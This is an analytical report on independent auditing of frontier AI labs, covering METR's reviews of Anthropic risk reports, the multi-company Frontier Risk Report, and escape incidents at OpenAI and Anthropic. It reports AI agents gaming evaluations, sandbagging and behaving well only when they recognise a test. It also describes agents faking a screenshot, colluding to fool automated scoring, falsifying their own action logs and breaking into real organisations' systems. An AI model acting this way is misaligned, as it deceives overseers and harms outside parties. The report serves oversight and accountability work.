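A model that recognises tests weakens the bound further. Suppose it recognises 900 of the 1,000 runs as tests and behaves perfectly in those, however it would behave in real use. Only the other 100 runs are then informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million real runs. The tester doesn't know which runs those were, or whether there were any. If the model recognises every test, the clean record puts no limit on its failure rate in real use.

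This seems to be a practical problem. Charnock and colleagues note Apollo Research's concern that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested. Apollo also found o3 and o4-mini deliberately underperforming in evaluations, but its tests give a model a goal and push it hard to pursue that goal, so they show what a model can do more than how often it would do it. METR saw no deliberate underperformance in o3's output, but OpenAI conceded in its summary that the output would not necessarily reveal it and that detecting it reliably would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. The summary also suggests testing models during development, because tests of a finished model support only limited assurances.

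Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI systems were at least a few months away from being capable of very sophisticated scheming to undermine an audit, and those months have now passed. More test runs won't solve the problem of a model that recognises tests and changes its behaviour. That is the best argument for giving outsiders the model's raw reasoning, its internal signals and records of its behaviour in real use.

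### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, that describe how far a reader can rely on an auditor's conclusion. The levels don't grade the company, so an auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible. At each higher level the auditor takes less on the company's word, and at AAL-4 the conclusion should hold even if the company is trying to cheat.

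| Level | What it requires | What it could catch | What it could miss | Rough cost and readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions, raw reasoning, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Any deliberate concealment; systems the company did not mention | $300,000 to $600,000; possible now |
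| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, log samples, incident records, interviews across departments | Cherry-picked results; rules that staff ignore in the areas examined | Trouble in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and the authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
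| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with surprise inspections and tests of the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

They put the best current practice at AAL-1 and concede that some other professions would not call work at that level an audit. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume the other was cheating.

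The dates for the higher levels depend on heavy investment, and the proposal calls the levels preliminary sketches. Each level also combines criteria, such as access and verification, and an audit can meet one without the other. METR's staff inside Anthropic probably have access beyond AAL-1, but the level of their conclusions also depends on how much they verify for themselves.

An auditor at the higher levels has to judge the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. Brundage and colleagues add that the safety of the whole can't simply be inferred from the safety of its parts. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry out the same work when software breaks it into small steps and submits them one at a time. Conversely, good controls can keep a model with alarming abilities fairly safe. So they want auditors to examine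 computing hardware and management as well as models.

This is convincing up to a point, but it makes the verdict harder to reach. A tester can say fairly precisely how often one model failed one test, but there is no agreed method for combining such results with interviews, security findings and chip records into one judgement of a company. The proposal lists that as a task for research. A customer choosing a model for a hospital may also care more about that model than about the rest of the company. Until the research is done, a narrow finding that states its limits will often be more useful than a broad one.

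### Cost, secrecy and checklists

Cost is the least persuasive objection for the largest companies, since even several million dollars a year is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. The burden is heavier for small developers, and a company that pays for audits while its rivals don't is at a disadvantage, which is why Brundage and colleagues want the whole industry to take part. They expect automation to lower the price but admit that higher stakes may raise it again. People are probably scarcer than money, both the auditors and the company engineers who have to set up access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms to reduce negotiation and putting one employee in charge of dealing with the evaluators.

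Security is a more serious objection. Next-word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, white-box access might let someone reconstruct parts of the model, and a helpful-only version would be useful to a criminal. An evaluator who works for several companies may also carry ideas between them. The usual proposed safeguards are on-site work, monitored laptops, confidentiality contracts, and dividing sensitive material among different auditors. Companies already accept such arrangements when a potential buyer inspects their books. These safeguards seem sufficient for grey-box access, which Charnock and colleagues say is clearly within reach today.

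White-box access depends more on tools that are not ready. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system in which a sealed part of the chip runs the test, so that the evaluator can't see the model and the company can't see the questions. As of January 2026 they had tested it only with small models that were not in commercial use.

The lack of agreed criteria is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues propose drawing criteria from laws, technical standards, companies' own promises and expert advice. They also want auditors to write down their tests and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can change the standard afterwards. A useful suggestion is to give two auditors the same evidence and measure how often they agree. If they seldom agree, an AAL-2 verdict depends mostly on which auditor gave it, however much access that auditor had.

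Brundage and colleagues warn that once criteria exist, companies will learn to satisfy them without becoming safer. They draw this lesson from financial auditing, where inspectors have criticised audit firms for ticking boxes and missing larger problems. Besides letting auditors choose their own measures, they want secret test questions, open-ended attempts to break the system, and the freedom to follow a lead outside the original scope. But they recognise that loose rules encourage companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. To counter this, the oversight body they propose could repeat an audit with the same access and withdraw a careless auditor's licence.

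## What did reviewers find when they checked Anthropic's safety reports?

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In a risk report, a company argues that the danger of its models causing a catastrophe is at a stated level. METR agreed with the stated level in all five reviews but disputed part of Anthropic's case each time.

Nearly all the evidence of this kind concerns Anthropic. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in the company's first such report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), that they knew of no similar document from another frontier developer. The closest equivalent for other companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise in which Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part.

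### What a risk report argues

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document of test results, with each model it releases. A risk report combines those results with what the company knows about its safeguards to support an overall rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the current version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It covers all the company's models, including those only its staff use, and four dangers: sabotage by a model, automated research that advances technology dangerously fast, help with known chemical or biological weapons, and help with new ones.

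Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risks from sabotage and known weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new weapons "low" with substantial uncertainty. Its summary gives no probabilities for these ratings, so a reviewer who agrees that a risk is "low" may have a different probability in mind than Anthropic does.

The pilot report shows how such an argument works. Anthropic made three general claims about Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model:

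- It was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

Anthropic then applied these claims to nine ways a model could cause disaster, such as planting a flaw in code, corrupting the training data of later models, or copying itself outside the company.

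The three claims depend on one another. A model that could hide its reasoning might also pass the tests for dangerous goals and evade monitors. If the second claim fails, much of the evidence for the third no longer holds.

### How METR reviews one

For the pilot, Anthropic sent a small team at METR a draft on 20 August 2025, including the passages it planned to redact and the replacement text, and the two sides talked in a shared Slack channel. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also read samples from earlier safety tests and a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. Anthropic let METR ask Apollo Research about tests on an early version of Opus 4.

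METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions its judgement would depend on. One was that no training had quietly reduced the model's dangerous abilities. Another was that METR's access was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers.

Because the questionnaire answers came from Anthropic itself, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed one person by the time it published. That employee's account did not differ substantially from the company's answers, but one interview is weak support for such an important checklist.

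METR also compared the full report with the public version, found the redactions reasonable, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Anthropic checked METR's review before publication under a non-disclosure agreement and changed nothing.

One weakness in the process, which an accountant would notice, is that METR was partly judging its own suggestions. A few METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts before the official review began, and Anthropic then revised the report in response to the review. The revisions improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor. In 2026 METR dealt with this weakness by reviewing the original and revised versions separately and recommending that readers use the review of the original.

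| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR on the claim | METR on the case for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low but not negligible | Agreed | Mostly sound, with three significant issues |
| 12 March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 is very low but not negligible | Agreed | Several weak steps |
| 8 May 2026 | Risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 is very low | Agreed, because of later evidence | Inadequate |
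| 20 October 2026 | Risk from misalignment, as of July 2026, is low | Agreed, as a best guess | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| 5 November 2026 | Risk from automated research, as of July 2026, is low | Agreed | Models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

### The pilot: habits that need no plan

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in the pilot was over whether a model could hide bad motives without reasoning about how to do it. Anthropic argued that the model would have to work out how to hide them, and would do so visibly in its written reasoning. METR replied that training might have taught the model to keep quiet about such motives by habit.

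METR's review described one way this could happen. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 not to cheat on its tasks, but only against the cheating it caught. That could teach a model either to cheat less or to hide its cheating better. As evidence that Opus 4 had not learned to hide it, Anthropic reported that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code. Anthropic argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model were learning to hide. METR did not think that followed, because nobody knows what rates to expect in either case.

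The same objection applies to safety tests. Anthropic had argued only that Opus 4 could not deceive people on complex tasks. Recognising a test may be a simple task that a model could learn to do without writing anything down.

METR was also unimpressed by an exercise in which auditors found a hidden flaw that Anthropic had planted in a model. The flaw was broad, common and easy to trigger, so METR learned little about whether auditors would catch a rare or subtle one.

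Despite these worries, METR largely agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It thought Opus 4 was too limited to do much harm even if some of them were right, and that experience with earlier models made the worries less likely to be right.

Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model trained to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may stop revealing what it is really doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem for several models. Bowman and colleagues say the work with both review teams supported changes to training meant to keep the model's reasoning honest and easy to monitor. They did not accept every criticism and published without waiting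 for agreement on the rest.

### Claude Opus 4.6: agreement on other grounds

Anthropic also rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report's 11 February 2026 version and its 3 March revision. It agreed with the rating and thought most of the evidence was clearly presented, but doubted that the tests for bad behaviour were sensitive enough. The model might have recognised some of them as tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

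METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is available only after release, so anyone deciding beforehand whether to release the model would have had less evidence that it was safe.

The May review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The fear is that such automation could upset the balance of power between countries or, if the models had dangerous goals, let them cause great harm themselves. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model.

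METR thought the survey showed very little because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions unreliably. Even if all 20 people in a survey say that a model could not replace a researcher, up to about 14% of their colleagues might still think that it could. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

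A larger objection was that Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research. AI that does half the work could greatly speed up research, and METR thought this could add to the same danger long before full automation.

METR said that, based only on the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

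### October 2026: agreeing with a conclusion that the evidence does not establish

Anthropic published its next report, *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting against the intentions of the people who run them, from "very low but not negligible" to "low". The report sets out a longer argument than the pilot, with eight numbered claims. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, and that harm from the misbehaviour it knows about should be low. It considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about and that is present across all of the model's behaviour. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, so its argument depends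 heavily on the claim that it doesn't exist.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

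The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that were not in the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

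The risk of catastrophe depends on both whether a model would do serious harm and whether it could. Suppose that Anthropic's evidence can't bring the chance of serious misalignment below 20%, but that only one misaligned model in a hundred, at present levels of ability, could cause a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.2%, which many people would call low. If a later model were capable enough to succeed one time in four, the same evidence about its goals would leave a risk of 5%. These numbers are invented, but they show why METR's agreement applies only to models of roughly present ability.

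The weakness of the methods also matters because it limits how much the rating should change a reader's confidence. Suppose a reader already thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low, and Anthropic's methods would produce a rating of "low" 90% of the time when the risk is low. If they would also produce that rating 60% of the time when it is not, the rating should raise the reader's confidence only to about 86%. If they would wrongly produce it just 10% of the time, confidence should rise to about 97%. METR's criticism suggests that Anthropic's report is closer to the first case, though METR gave no such figures.

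Judged as an audit of Anthropic's argument, METR's October review was closer to a refusal than to a pass. An accountant with evidence this thin would have had to decline to give an opinion, and could not have given even limited assurance, because METR had found a good deal to object to.

METR's practice is arguably more useful to the public than a refusal would be, because METR told people exposed to a risk its best guess of how large the risk is and the reasons for that guess. But a headline that METR agrees with Anthropic can lead readers to think METR checked the company's reasoning and found it sound, when in May and October 2026 METR found it unsound.

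The reasons for agreement have also become less durable. In the pilot, Anthropic could say that Opus 4 often failed on tasks longer than tens of minutes. By February, it described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that take a specialist hours. METR had warned in the pilot that Anthropic would need better ways to establish the upper limit of future models' abilities, including on tasks that take tens or hundreds of hours. A year later, METR's agreement still depended mainly on the claim that the models' abilities were limited.

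METR expected future reviews to have different terms, because Anthropic had just announced that it would give METR staff close to the same access as an employee.

### November 2026: a threshold that may already have passed

The last review returned to automated research, with much better access. Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data with METR, partly for a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

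An early-warning threshold is meant to signal a danger before it arrives. If the models had crossed it, the danger could still have been low, but the company should have started treating the next stage as near. Anthropic sets these thresholds itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and it had changed the one for automated AI research since its previous risk report.

Despite METR's doubt, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 within days without declaring that they had crossed the threshold. The two are versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards. The blogger thezvi argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic could not confidently take that position after METR's study. METR had reviewed July's models, so its study did not directly contradict the company's judgement of a model released in November. Still, the newer model was more capable, so if the July models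 had plausibly crossed the threshold, it is hard to see why this one would not have.

### Biological and chemical weapons

METR's five reviews did not cover weapons, which SecureBio examined in a pilot review.

Anthropic's case on weapons rests on different evidence from its case on misalignment. For existing weapons, Anthropic concedes that Opus 4.6 knows a great deal of biology and chemistry, so its rating depends on safeguards, mainly filters that check conversations as they happen, and on vetting the users it exempts from them. For new weapons, Anthropic argues in its February report that the model can't yet give well-funded teams much help, but admits that this judgement is uncertain.

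A biologist can test the second argument by watching experts try to use the model. The first also depends on whether the filters were switched on. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had 133 million exchanges with its models over eleven months, roughly 400,000 a day, while the bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a smaller danger than anonymous customers, but a reviewer who relies on a company's description of its filters would never discover such a gap. To find it, a reviewer needs server records and a list of every way people can reach the model.

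### Has a review delayed a release?

No METR review of an Anthropic risk report has delayed or stopped the release of a model. Most of them came too late to do so. Anthropic was already selling Opus 4 when METR began the pilot, and METR published its first review of Opus 4.6 weeks after the model's release. The October and November reviews appeared 97 and 113 days, respectively, after the dates they covered.

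Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but chose not to make them generally available until June, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company wanted stronger protection against their use in cyberattacks, and in the meantime offered them only to selected partners. Amodei presented this as a costly choice made for safety. Thezvi accepts that Anthropic's safety decisions have been costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

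*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reported that US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, but Anthropic kept Mythos 5 limited to a group of approved organisations. Neither the company's delay nor the government's order resulted from a review of a risk report.

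Reviewers have no formal power to block a major advance in capability. Under Anthropic's safety framework, that power lies with senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside reviews of its risk reports.

Since METR has agreed with every rating so far, nobody knows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a risk was high. The closest test was the disagreement over the early-warning threshold, in which Anthropic kept to its own judgement. Reviewers have had more effect on how Anthropic trains later models. For example, METR's questions in the pilot uncovered pressure on written reasoning.

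## What have reviews of several companies, and of incidents, added?

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports each began with a document Anthropic had written. In 2026 METR also did work that did not start from a company's own argument, some of it covering OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain how AI agents in their tests had got into other organisations' computers, and both asked METR to investigate.

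### Four companies at once

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot study of the AI agents that companies use internally, which can be more capable than anything sold to customers. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

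METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could reveal. METR combined that material with its own tests and published sources in one public report. Because METR assessed companies rather than individual models, it can repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a product launch.

The main question was whether agents inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. On opportunity, Google told METR that staff used AI in "almost all work that involves writing code", according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Agents often had permissions like those of human employees, and METR knew of no company that strictly required human oversight of agents' actions.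 On motive, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents had gone beyond their tasks, deceived their operators, or both. On the hardest test tasks, 16% of successful runs involved cheating.

The evidence for motive seems weaker than the evidence for means or opportunity. One agent faked a screenshot to pass off a task as finished, which is far from setting up a secret operation. But it does show that agents will deceive people when that helps them complete a task, and METR's conclusion did not require much more. METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against a company's security and monitoring. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a second study for late 2026.

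METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and companies did remove interesting details that supported its main claims. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so readers learn that agents at these companies could plausibly go rogue, but not whether Google guards against this better than Meta does. SpaceX's AI division is not among the participants, but any company could withdraw without METR announcing it, so readers can't tell whether it refused, left or was never invited.

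Much of the evidence was public before METR wrote about it, including most of the 44 incidents. The new part was that someone outside the companies had used their unreleased models and seen how those models were monitored. In March METR also reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI. These exercises are the clearest cases of outsiders finding faults in a company's defences rather than in its arguments.

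### Is AI speeding up Anthropic's research?

METR's November review found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early-warning threshold. The review drew on a much larger study that METR ran from 12 August to 29 October and described in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, dangerous abilities could appear with little warning.

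Anthropic gave METR figures on each stage of training and the computing power it used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for future models. METR also interviewed staff. For the basic measurement it used an Anthropic version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, and compared two rates of growth:

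acceleration = (index growth per year since October 2025) / (index growth per year before)

The index was rising an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR said Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR's overall conclusion had a wider range, from about 1.3 to 3, and applied to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure.

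METR found the acceleration harder to explain than to measure. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. People still ran the research and used models mainly as assistants, though METR saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported some disagreement and uncertainty within the team. But METR's researchers had not expected a large acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so their finding probably did not just reflect their expectations.

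Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that it made them about 12 times as productive. This could be consistent with a twofold acceleration. If AI does 55% of the work 12 times faster, and the other 45%, such as waiting for a training run to finish, takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of the original time. But these estimates are the same unreliable kind of evidence as Anthropic's earlier staff survey, and they deserve much less weight than the benchmark scores.

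In September, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures something different from METR's figure, because a model can speed up a project without leading it. If people did the other 74% at their old pace, total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times what they produced alone. By that rough calculation, most of the acceleration METR measured would have to come from AI's help on projects that people led, which fits what METR saw.

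METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

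The public sentence was true if Anthropic's central estimate was right, but a reader could as easily have taken it to mean 1.3 as 1.97. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed what the public wording left out. The difference between the two figures matters for Anthropic's safety framework. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the study and the framework together and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

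Anthropic had already disclosed that AI was speeding up its work, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before the study, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5. Outsiders did not have the scores of the unreleased models. With only the public models, thezvi argues, one could still claim that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but the scores of the unreleased models rule that out.

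### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it complained that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for them. For example, METR had seen no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Some of the cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept secret, so METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

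Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The twofold figure therefore depends partly on METR's judgement of evidence that readers can't see. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its opinion far more than was ideal.

Anthropic said it had aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced a longer defence by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing what drove the speedup might show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

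That argument is reasonable but also convenient, since a company that cared only about its trade secrets would have made many of the same cuts. No regulator can check METR's work on the hidden evidence the way the US audit regulator can check an accounting firm's. A second group of researchers with the same access could check it instead, without publishing anything that would help a competitor.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

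On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity tests had escaped an isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. It gave more detail at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

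METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises instead of the two they had planned. They returned after their first report to ask how OpenAI had assembled the data, and again after their second to work on a fuller set. They ended up with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning.

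OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they worked together on ways to fool the test's automated scoring. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

OpenAI had already disclosed the agents' message board in its conference talk. The outsiders' report was the first independent account of how the agents divided up the work and why they joined in. It also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. Reviews of this kind depend on transcripts, so if an agent can edit its own record, reviewers need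 a second one that the agent can't reach.

METR set out the investigation's limits. The three researchers had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope, which left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, its investigation process and its planned fixes. The researchers did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and checking it was not part of their job, so METR's report is a separate account of the event and not an audit of OpenAI's.

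When Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked OpenAI about the incidents, the company cited the METR and Redwood assessments along with its own publications. Casar called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. The researchers had seen over a thousand unredacted transcripts, but judging whether OpenAI's security had been adequate was outside their scope. Still, the newsletter Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to make so much public.

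### The transcripts Anthropic missed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything.

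Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company had found a set that its first search had missed. These also involved internet access and included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

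The first search covered a tiny part of the later total. If Anthropic had drawn its 141,006 transcripts at random from the 481 million, the chance that any given transcript was among them would have been

141,006 / 481,000,000 ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%, one chance in 3,400. The four incidents involved seven runs, so a random sample of that size would have had only about a 0.2% chance of including even one. The first search found six of the seven. It was not random. Anthropic had picked out cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and because it wanted to disclose quickly, it had relied on an "agentic search", in which AI agents look for the relevant material.

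Targeting was the right choice for events this rare, but it depends on knowing where to look. Anthropic could not have learned from the 141,006 transcripts that its search was missing something. A random sample of the same size would not have been reassuring either. By the rule of three, even if all 141,006 transcripts were clean, there could still be about 10,000 bad ones among the 481 million. Searching nearly everything was the only convincing option, and it was feasible because a machine did the reading.

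The wide automated search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging. However, a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. The company also tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's targets as simulated. A reviewer could test the wide search by planting disguised incidents in the records and counting how many it finds.

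Anthropic, not METR's researchers, found the missing transcripts, because it had to hand over its records and looked again. An outside review can lead a company to find such gaps even if the reviewer examines nothing. Published reviews would not show this effect unless the company disclosed it, as Anthropic did.

In its September assessment, Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. After more analysis, it had concluded that the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue. In July, it had also been somewhat reassured that the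 newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real. But when researchers restarted that model from earlier points in the same run, it usually kept attacking.

Anthropic made this correction before any outside findings were available. METR had signed an agreement to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gave it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who would be allowed to share confidential information. As of 5 November, METR's list of updates included no findings from that work. For now, the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account of what caused the incidents, though the company has shown that it will revise that account.

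### Incidents that no company reports

Outsiders investigated these incidents because the companies had found and announced them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the database behind the 44 cases in the Frontier Risk Report, has the same weakness because it relies mostly on public reporting. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. In one exception, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic left that incident out of its September assessment and planned to examine it later.

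METR has proposed that companies track such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data, because a transcript of what a model did seldom shows how training led it to do so.

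On 30 September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI agent incidents. The written testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), begins with policymakers' need for reliable facts about what AI systems have done. Painter told the senators that agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days, that they work so fast and in such numbers that people often can't supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI to monitor other AI. Painter asked companies and the government to publish more about what models can do, how well safeguards work and which incidents have occurred (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

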